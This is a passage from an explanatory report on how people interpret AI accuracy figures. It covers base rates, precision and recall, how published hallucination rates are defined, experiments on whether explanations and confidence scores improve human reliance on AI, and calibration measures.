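The test is right in 95 + 9,405 = 9,500 cases, so it is 95% accurate. But only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct. Someone who gets an alarm and assumes they have a 95% chance of being ill overestimates that chance by a factor of about six. The test misses few ill people, but there are so many healthy people that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than correct ones.

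The share of correct alarms depends on how common the disease is:

correct alarms = (sensitivity × share ill) ÷ [sensitivity × share ill + (1 − specificity) × share healthy]

With a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the test is 95% accurate in every row of this table:

| Share of people who are ill | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |
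| 0.1% | 2% |

The natural reading of "95% accurate" is therefore right only if half of the people who take the test are ill. Test sets are sometimes split this evenly because developers need enough examples of the disease to measure sensitivity, but the people who later take the test rarely are.

An alarm that is right 16% of the time can still be useful, because it means a person's chance of being ill is 16% instead of 1%. That is a good reason for a second test but not for surgery. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable than a reader would expect from "95%", since only five of the 9,410 people without one are ill.

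Accuracy can also make a useless system look better than a useful one. A program that told all 10,000 people they were healthy would be right 9,900 times. It would be 99% accurate, four points more than the real test, but would miss all 100 people who were sick. Saylor Academy's course text *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* gives the same example and recommends other measures when one outcome is rare or one kind of mistake is more serious.

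A system's accuracy figure can improve even though the system stays the same. In a test on 100 images, 20 of them melanomas, the mole app was 90% accurate and 78% of its "melanoma" answers were correct. Suppose 10,000 members of the public use it and 1% have a melanoma. With the same sensitivity (70%) and specificity (95%), the app catches 70 of the 100 melanomas and raises 495 false alarms. Its accuracy rises to almost 95%, because it classifies healthy moles correctly more often than melanomas and they now make up a larger share of the cases. The company could truthfully advertise this higher figure, although only 70 of the app's 565 "melanoma" answers, or 12%, would be correct.

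### Which mistakes people mind

In the disease example, 9,405 of the 9,500 correct answers are negative results for healthy people. People may hardly notice these. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) gives the example of a burglar alarm. The owner cares whether an alarm is genuine and whether the system misses a burglar, but probably does not count the nights it correctly stayed silent. The study therefore left these cases out and asked how people weigh precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, against recall, or sensitivity.

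Fifty people rated imaginary systems. One monitored household appliances, another located colleagues at work, and two were burglar alarms that recognised strangers. One alarm texted the owner, and the other called the police. For each system, participants read up to 16 descriptions with different levels of precision and recall, and rated how likely they were to find the accuracy acceptable.

The descriptions gave counts instead of percentages because research suggests that people reason better with counts. For example, a household might use its clothes dryer ten times in three months. The monitor correctly reports eight of these uses, mistakes two for another appliance, and twice reports the dryer when something else is running. Its recall and precision are both 8 out of 10.

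Kay and colleagues found that a weighted average of the two measures predicted the ratings well:

score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α)

The number α measures how much weight people give precision relative to recall. At 0.5, the two matter equally. Below 0.5, people mind missed cases more, and above 0.5, they mind false alarms more. Among the 24 people who rated both burglar alarms, α was 0.42 for the one that sent a text message and 0.53 for the one that called the police.

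The difference sounds small, but it can reverse a choice. Suppose one alarm system catches every burglar but half of its alarms are false, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. Another never raises a false alarm but misses half of the burglars. These are their scores:

| | Catches every burglar, half of alarms false | No false alarms, misses half of burglars |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a text message (α = 0.42) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
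| Calls the police (α = 0.53) | 0.69 | 0.72 |

People would prefer the first system if it sent a text message and the second if it called the police. After a false text message, the owner only has to glance at the phone, but a false call to the police is embarrassing and may be expensive. The estimate of 0.53 is close to 0.5, so it is only weak evidence that people put precision first for the police alarm. There is stronger evidence that they tolerate false alarms less when the police are involved.

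Whether a system is accurate enough depends on what happens after it gives an answer. A test whose alarms are right 16% of the time might be acceptable if each alarm led to a quick blood test, but not if it led to an operation. A single accuracy figure cannot reflect this. Neither can the F1 score, which developers often use to combine precision and recall, because it weights them equally.

Kay and colleagues also asked 22 people about the weather forecasts they used. Of these, 88% thought it was worse for a forecast to miss rain than to predict rain that didn't come. The researchers could compare people's ratings with the accuracy of real forecasts in Seattle, which most surveys of this kind cannot do. People found the forecasts they used more acceptable than imaginary forecasts with the same accuracy, and differences in accuracy affected their ratings of the real forecasts less.

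This is a reason to be cautious about every study in which people only read about a system. A figure that seems too low when people read it may be good enough in daily life, where a forecast is also free, convenient and familiar. People may also not notice a difference in accuracy that they said would matter to them. The samples were small, though, and a wrong weather forecast is easier to forgive than a wrong diagnosis.

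### What a "hallucination rate" counts

So far, the figures have all been shares of the cases in a test. Companies also publish percentages of something else, which are even easier to misread. For example, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in November 2026. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Many readers will conclude that 59% of the model's answers are false, which is far from the truth.

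The figure comes from a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain, the models have to answer from memory, without searching the web. They may also decline to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate is calculated as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

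This formula excludes correct answers. The rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

The difference is large for a model that knows a lot. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. So out of 100 questions, it got 79 right and 12 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other nine. Three different error rates follow from these rounded figures:

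| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| Wrong answers among right and wrong answers | 12 ÷ 91 | 13% |
| Hallucination rate | 12 ÷ 21 | 57% |

All three are correct, but they measure different things. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the second. The third is useful to someone who plans to ask about obscure facts and wants to know whether the model will respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

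Readers cannot tell from a 59% hallucination rate alone how often GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong. They also need its accuracy, which Artificial Analysis does not give in the announcement, though it does rank the model second to Claude Fable 5.2. If the model answered 75 of 100 questions correctly, a 59% hallucination rate would mean about 15 wrong answers (0.59 × 25). If it answered 60 correctly, there would be about 24 (0.59 × 40).

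A lower hallucination rate does not even guarantee fewer wrong answers. Here are two imaginary models that each face 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 60 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 25% |

Model A never declines a question it can't answer correctly, which is a fault, but it gives half as many wrong answers as Model B. The measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined, so a model can score well while answering few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in the test, at 8%.

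Even people who write about AI for a living can define these figures incorrectly. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports that an older model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, the model answered 54 correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the other 46, or about 40. Subtracting those 40 from the 54 right answers gives a net score of about 14, close to the 13 in the article.

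OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* uses "hallucination rate" in two other senses, the share of claims that were incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. These were 4.5% and 4.8% for GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, and 12.7% and 22.0% for an earlier model, o3, so the choice between two reasonable definitions can nearly double the rate. The ChatGPT figures also come from ordinary conversations in which the model could search the web, while the knowledge test consists of hard questions without any search, so comparing 4.8% with 59% would not show which model was more truthful.

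Comparisons within one test are safer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's hallucination rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%. If two models answer the same number of questions correctly, their numbers of wrong answers are proportional to their hallucination rates, so Astra would give about 45% fewer wrong answers than Sol. The claim is a fair summary as long as accuracy didn't fall, and Artificial Analysis reports that it didn't.

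The rate rose from 51% to 59% between September and November, but it would be less safe to conclude from this that OpenAI's models got worse. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and that change alone lowers most models' scores.

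## Accuracy figures compared with explanations

Someone who correctly interprets "90% accurate" still doesn't know why the system gave a particular answer, or whether that answer is among the 10% that are wrong. Developers often try to fill this gap by showing an explanation next to the answer. A user who saw that the system had a bad reason for its answer could then reject the answer, instead of relying entirely on the average accuracy.

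Experiments use several kinds of explanation. Some highlight the words or pixels that most influenced an answer, and others are bar charts showing what counted for and against a job applicant. Language models write out their reasons in prose. A few models are so simple that users can see the whole calculation, such as a formula that adds a fixed amount to an apartment's price for every bathroom.

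A useful explanation leads people to accept more of the right answers or fewer of the wrong ones. If they accept more of both, the explanation may only have made the system more persuasive. This can happen because people often respond to a reason without examining it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) describes a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. People were more likely to agree to a request if it came with a reason, and a nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a meaningful one. When agreeing took more effort, they paid attention, and the meaningful reason worked better.

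### Highlighted words in tweets

Papenmeier and colleagues tested whether AI explanations have a similar effect. They analysed data from 286 people who judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's verdict on each tweet. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. (To make the worst one, the researchers trained the best one on reversed labels.) Some participants also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. Participants then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

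| Classifier's accuracy | No highlighting | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more for trust than explanations do. The table as a whole supports this, but mainly because it includes a classifier that was almost always wrong. Trust in the other two classifiers differed by 0.1 to 0.5 points, and highlighting changed it by up to 0.4 points. Accuracy and explanations therefore had effects of a similar size among systems that someone might use. The explanations never increased trust. The researchers suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do and are disappointed to see it rely on words that seem irrelevant.

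Participants who saw the influential words highlighted reported less trust in the 97% classifier but adopted more of its mistakes. When the classifier was wrong and a participant had been right, the participant switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time with highlighting and 6% of the time without it. However, the classifier made only about one mistake per participant, so each percentage comes from roughly 30 answers at most.

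### Seeing the whole formula

Highlighted words reveal only a little about how a classifier works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of showing people a model's entire formula. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two facts about an apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the price it produced. All versions of the model gave the same prices for ordinary apartments, so any differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

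The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others guessed the model's price before seeing it. Those who could see the two-fact formula missed by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 and $239,000 for the two groups who could not see a formula. People who saw the eight-fact formula missed by $261,000, so seeing it didn't help.

The short formula gave people a measurable kind of understanding, but it did not help them use the model better. The model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than the participants did, so they would have done better by staying close to its prices. People who saw the short formula stayed no closer than people who saw no formula.

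The experiment also included a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the model's estimate by $700,000, far more than they were worth. People who saw the formula corrected the estimate less than those who didn't, although the researchers had expected them to notice the problem and correct it. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

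In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw a model, and seeing its formula no longer affected how well they corrected its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and that pricing it first had made them look more closely. They tested this on another 800 people by warning half when an apartment was unusual. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw the formula corrected the price less, as before. The people who were warned corrected it more, and the formula made no difference.

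These results are a problem for Buijsman's view that explanations disappoint in experiments only because they fail to produce understanding. Participants became better at predicting the model's outputs but made no better use of the model. Buijsman could reply that applying a formula is a limited kind of understanding. To use the model well, people also needed to know that a formula that suits ordinary apartments may fail for unusual ones. The warning gave them some of this knowledge in a single message and worked better than the formula.

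### Reasons for wrong answers

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), an online hiring study from Saarland University, gave participants a direct way to catch an AI system's mistakes. The 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw the system's suitability score for each applicant, and then gave their own. Three of the system's scores were accurate, meaning they matched the judgement of a group of graduate students in organisational psychology. The other three were 40% too low.

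Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected each score. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well, so the chart might count an applicant's English against them even though the CV described it as fluent. The researchers hoped that participants would notice such contradictions and reject the score.

When the scores were accurate, the chart had little effect. When the scores were too low, people who saw the chart stayed closer to them than those who didn't. The chart also made people feel they understood the system better (3.04 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale), but they did not report more trust in it and were no more likely to find a wrong score surprising. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality, or may feel they understand a score and stop examining it.

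The effect was small. Whether people saw the chart accounted for about 3% of the variation in how far they moved from the wrong scores. The researchers also found it in an exploratory analysis, after their original prediction had failed. The chart weakened participants' resistance to the wrong scores but did not remove it. Overall, participants moved an average of about 27 points away from the wrong scores, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones.

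Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, found a larger effect in a study of tools for checking whether AI answers are true. They recruited 162 people in the US to check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and the researchers replaced about 30% of them with plausible false ones. One group of 54 checked the answers against the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and a third read an explanation by a language model without access to the article.

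The explanations saved time. People took 25 seconds per correct judgement with them, 33 seconds with the paragraphs and 46 seconds with the article. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, which was between 81% and 86%. But people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were true. Together, these figures imply roughly the following:

| What people saw | True answers they accepted | False answers they accepted |
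|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% |

The accuracy scores were similar, but the errors behind them differed greatly. People with explanations accepted almost every true answer, but they accepted most of the false ones too. Their overall accuracy stayed high because most answers were true. If half of the answers had been false and acceptance rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have been about 69% with explanations and 82% with either of the alternatives. The explanations did the most harm when an answer summarised several parts of an article, which is harder to check than a place name.

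The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage, however. The researchers told the language model to justify every answer, true or false, and it only sometimes flagged a false one. But they told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had some reason to believe they were reading an independent opinion. The study shows what happens when people mistake advocacy for checking, and an AI that had actually checked the answers might have helped them. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of explanation, such as a case for and against each answer, might reduce over-reliance.

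Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried this two-sided approach. They asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to eight problems in the style of a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. There were 25 people in each of five groups. The results for three of them were:

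| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. With arguments on both sides, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but they still judged only 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 54% without an explanation. With 200 judgements per group, this gap could easily be due to chance. People who read the model's full chain of reasoning also judged 60% correctly, accepting more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues add that such a chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like a record of that process.

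### Picture puzzles and word puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence for and against explanations. It reports three experiments with university students, who earned money for every correct answer. Two of the experiments used RAVEN puzzles, in which people look for a pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options.

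In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. The screen also displayed the AI's past accuracy, about 76%, so this is one of the few experiments to show what an explanation adds for people who already have an accuracy figure.

| | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
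| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate, but their confidence rose only with the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. The group was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the explanation, but the rise in confidence was unjustified.

In the second experiment, the researchers divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone, one saw only an AI's answers, and the other three saw the answers with a written explanation, a map of the influential parts of the image, or the probability the AI assigned to each option. The researchers chose ten puzzles, six of which the AI had solved. Students who worked alone were right 24.6% of the time, and the groups with AI help were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. There was no evidence that students did better with explanations,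 maps or probabilities than with the AI's answer alone. The best group did only about as well as someone who copied the AI every time, who would have scored 60%.

The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and its result was very different. The AI was again right on six of ten questions, and 80 students each saw one of four kinds of help:

| What students saw | Correct answers | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
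|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI's answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| AI's answer and an AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students with AI-written explanations followed more of the AI's correct advice and corrected more of its mistakes, though they still failed to correct about half of them. They scored 12.5 points more than they would have by copying the AI, a result that supporters of explanations hope for but experiments rarely find. Their 24-point lead over students who saw only the AI's answer is hard to dismiss, even though the groups were small and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from mistakes, which may be a copying error.

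One possible reason is that an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare the two line by line. With a RAVEN puzzle, the reader has to translate the written explanation back into shapes. The AI models also differed. ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT explanations, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes needed help counting the shapes, wrote the RAVEN ones. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the LSAT explanations worked better because of the task or because a better model wrote them.

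### Explanations that people can check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

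In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route did not measurably reduce over-reliance. In large mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right, up") helped no more than giving no explanation, because following it took too much work. In a small exploratory test, the highlighting changed colour where the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

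In the study of bonuses, 114 people worked on mazes, where extra effort helps. They accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, a ten-cent bonus had no detectable effect, but extra effort could not have helped much there, since nobody can verify a prediction about a stranger's date.

This account fits several other results. The LSAT explanations were probably easier to check than the RAVEN ones. People who read an explanation of a fact about an endangered animal could not check it, because they did not have the article. The hiring study fits less well, since participants had the CVs and could have compared them with the chart. Perhaps they did not think it was worth the effort, as they received no bonus for accurate ratings and some were psychology students taking part for course credit.

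If the aim is for people to check an AI's answers, showing them the underlying evidence may work better than giving them reasons. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They rated these documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they also had an explanation. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents, so the people who most need to check the evidence may be the least likely to do so.

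Evidence can also reassure people who never look at it. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which listing sources was associated with less over-reliance, although participants clicked on any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. Those sources were accurate, but a list of inaccurate ones might be just as reassuring. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave an answer little support. Evidence may also make people more cautious without changing how they act. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that links each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in research papers. The tool lowered participants' reported trust but did not significantly change how much they relied on the AI.

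The maze studies are the clearest success for explanations, but they do not show that understanding a system improves reliance. The highlighted route let people confirm the AI's answer for themselves without revealing how the AI had found the exit, so it worked as evidence about a single case. Many important decisions have no explanation that lets people confirm the answer this way. For instance, a map of the pixels that influenced the mole app does not prove that a mole is harmless.

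A dermatologist might get more out of such a map than a layperson would. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because most participants were lay people or students who spent less than an hour with an unfamiliar system. In the hiring study, about 40% of participants had experience in selecting applicants, and the chart's effect on them was not significantly different from its effect on the others. But people with recruiting experience may still not know how a particular system works and where it fails. The experiments show that a displayed explanation often makes people more confident or more compliant without improving their judgment, but leave open how people would use a system they had come to understand through training or long experience.

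## From an average score to a single answer

Explanations often fail to show users which answers to doubt. A number might do better if it describes the user's own case instead of the whole test. Suppose that 80 of every 100 moles people photograph are of common kinds and 20 are unusual, and that the mole app is right on 98% of the common moles but only 58% of the unusual ones:

0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90

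The overall figure is too low for most users and far too high for the rest. Of the app's ten mistakes in 100 cases, 8.4 on average concern unusual moles. Users who know which kind they have can save their doubts for those 20 cases. What they gain depends on who decides instead of the app:

| Who decides the 20 unusual cases | Right answers in 100 |
|---|---|
| The app | 90.0 |
| A user who is right 50% of the time | 88.4 |
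| A user who is right 60% of the time | 90.4 |
| A user who is right 80% of the time | 94.4 |
| A specialist who is right 95% of the time | 97.4 |

A layperson gains almost nothing by overruling the app, even on moles where it does little better than a coin toss, but can gain a lot by seeing a specialist. If the specialist examined 20 moles picked at random, only 91 of the 100 answers would be right. Choosing the unusual moles instead would add more than six right answers for the same number of appointments.

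### Confidence scores

Many systems can give a separate figure for every answer. A confidence score is the system's own estimate of how likely one particular answer is to be correct. Scores are calibrated if they match the results, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. To check this, testers put answers with similar scores into groups and compare each group's average score with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

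ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average score and share correct)

Suppose a system assigns 95% confidence to half of its answers, but only 85% of these are right. It assigns 65% confidence to the other half, and 60% of these are right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 percentage points.

Calibrated scores can still be useless. If the mole app marked every answer 90%, its calibration would be perfect, but its users would learn nothing beyond its average accuracy. To be useful, scores must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the app marked common moles 98% and unusual ones 58%, its scores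 would be calibrated and have an AUC of about 0.86, counting ties as half.

A classifier's score is usually the probability it assigns to its answer. With a language model, developers can use the probabilities it assigns to possible words, or ask it to write a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes evidence that these written scores partly imitate how people express certainty in the training data. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found written scores useful, and competitive with methods that need more computation. But equivalent requests for a score could produce numbers different enough to change a decision that depends on a cut-off, even when the answer was the same. Asking the model the same question several times isn't a reliable check, because it may confidently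 repeat a mistake. The paper recommends using the scores to decide what to check, and warns that they may falsely reassure people if the test cases differ from real use.

### When users see both accuracy and confidence

Rechkemmer and Yin tested how people combine these figures. Their 1,224 participants predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help, as in Yin and colleagues' experiments. The researchers varied the stated accuracy (60% or 90%), the accuracy participants learned about after the first 20 dates (55% or 95%), and the confidence scores (all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%). Participants saw a score with every prediction and estimated how likely the prediction was to be right. At the end, they rated their trust in the model.

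On the last 20 dates, all the models made the same predictions. The table shows how far the higher level of each figure raised beliefs, behaviour and self-reported trust, in standard deviations:

| | Higher confidence scores | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
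| Switch fraction | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people believe the predictions more, but had no detectable effect on how often they followed them or how much they said they trusted the model. The results were similar before the feedback, except for weak evidence of a small effect on behaviour. Stated accuracy had smaller effects than observed accuracy. After the feedback, higher stated accuracy made people switch more only if the model had also done well on the first 20 dates.

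Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. Perhaps people also switch only when their belief in a prediction passes some threshold, so a modest rise in belief changes few decisions. The rise in belief may itself be partly an illusion, because participants gave their estimate on the same 0-to-1 scale as the score they had just read and may have stayed close to that number.

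The design also made it hard for confidence scores to be useful. Each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so the experiment tested whether people trust a more confident model more, not whether they can use the scores to pick out its doubtful answers. In about half of the groups, the scores did not match how often the model was right. A calibrated model with scores of at least 80% would get 11 or fewer of 20 dates right only about 1% of the time, so participants who saw this had good reason to ignore the scores.

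### Better-placed trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 participants to guess whether people in a US census earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and occupation. Each participant judged 40 cases, eight from each of five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence as a count of how often it was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10".

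Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%, while participants without scores relied on it about equally at every confidence level. The scores had this effect even on people who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI before seeing its answer. This is what calibrated trust should look like, but it did not make the final answers significantly more accurate.

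The reason is the same as for the layperson with an unusual mole. The AI was right on 75% of the cases, participants alone were right on 65%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so when its confidence was low, their own answers were no better. When its confidence was high, they seldom disagreed with it, so their greater willingness to switch changed few answers. Some participants also knew whether the person was married, a fact the AI lacked, but this was only a small advantage. In a standard test, an AI with that fact was 84% accurate and one without it was 83% accurate.

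Each combination of conditions had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But even perfect use of the confidence scores would not have helped someone who could only choose between the AI's answer and a less accurate one of their own. Zhang and colleagues expect confidence scores to improve decisions when people and the AI make different mistakes. A low score can also be useful if it leads to another test or a second opinion, which participants could not get.

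### How sure a chatbot sounds

People who use a chatbot often see no score and have to judge its answers by their wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' impressions with the internal probabilities of three language models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The 301 participants read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, usually with an explanation. Without seeing the model's own probabilities, they estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

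The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants' estimates after reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations did not convey it.

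The researchers had the models write long explanations, short ones, or only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

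People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing responses, so a live test of matched wording would be stronger evidence.

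Again, the improvement did not lead to better decisions. Participants also gave their own answers to the exam questions, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39%. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they rightly doubted, and in the trivia experiments the researchers told them not to look anything up.

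The models in these experiments are now old, but later work has also found limited benefits from showing people a model's confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a high or low confidence rating. People who saw a high rating put the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low rating. The difference between correct and incorrect answers was the same, 3.77 versus 3.62.

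Once participants learned whether the answer was right, this affected their trust far more than any label did. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues found that trust fell especially far when a wrong answer had a high confidence rating, and they suggest that designers err on the side of low ratings. However, some of the extra fall may reflect the higher trust that the high rating had created. Wrong answers were also as likely as right ones to have a high rating, so the experiment could not show how much an accurate rating would help.

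Even an accurate rating can mislead people who misread it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A calibrated 85% would falsely reassure this person, because 15 in 100 such answers would still be wrong.

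More detailed uncertainty information does not necessarily help people judge an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with a language model's help. Half of the model's answers were wrong, but participants could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the argument or for each word, respectively. The group without it was right 66% of the time, and the other three were right between 62% and 65% of the time.

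The displays did change behaviour. People who saw uncertain words shaded in red agreed with the model on 73% of questions, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty, and they tended to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. People who saw uncertainty for each step became less confident in their own answers but searched the web on only about 25% of questions, compared with 34%. They may have seen the display as a substitute for checking. The model's scores came from methods that often produce overconfident estimates, so more informative scores might have worked better.

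### Learning where a system fails

Developers can publish separate results for different types of case, such as the 98% and 58% in the mole example, instead of scoring every answer. Users can then look up the figure for their case, if they can tell which type it is. For example, a person knows they took a photograph with a phone, but may not know that their mole is unusual.

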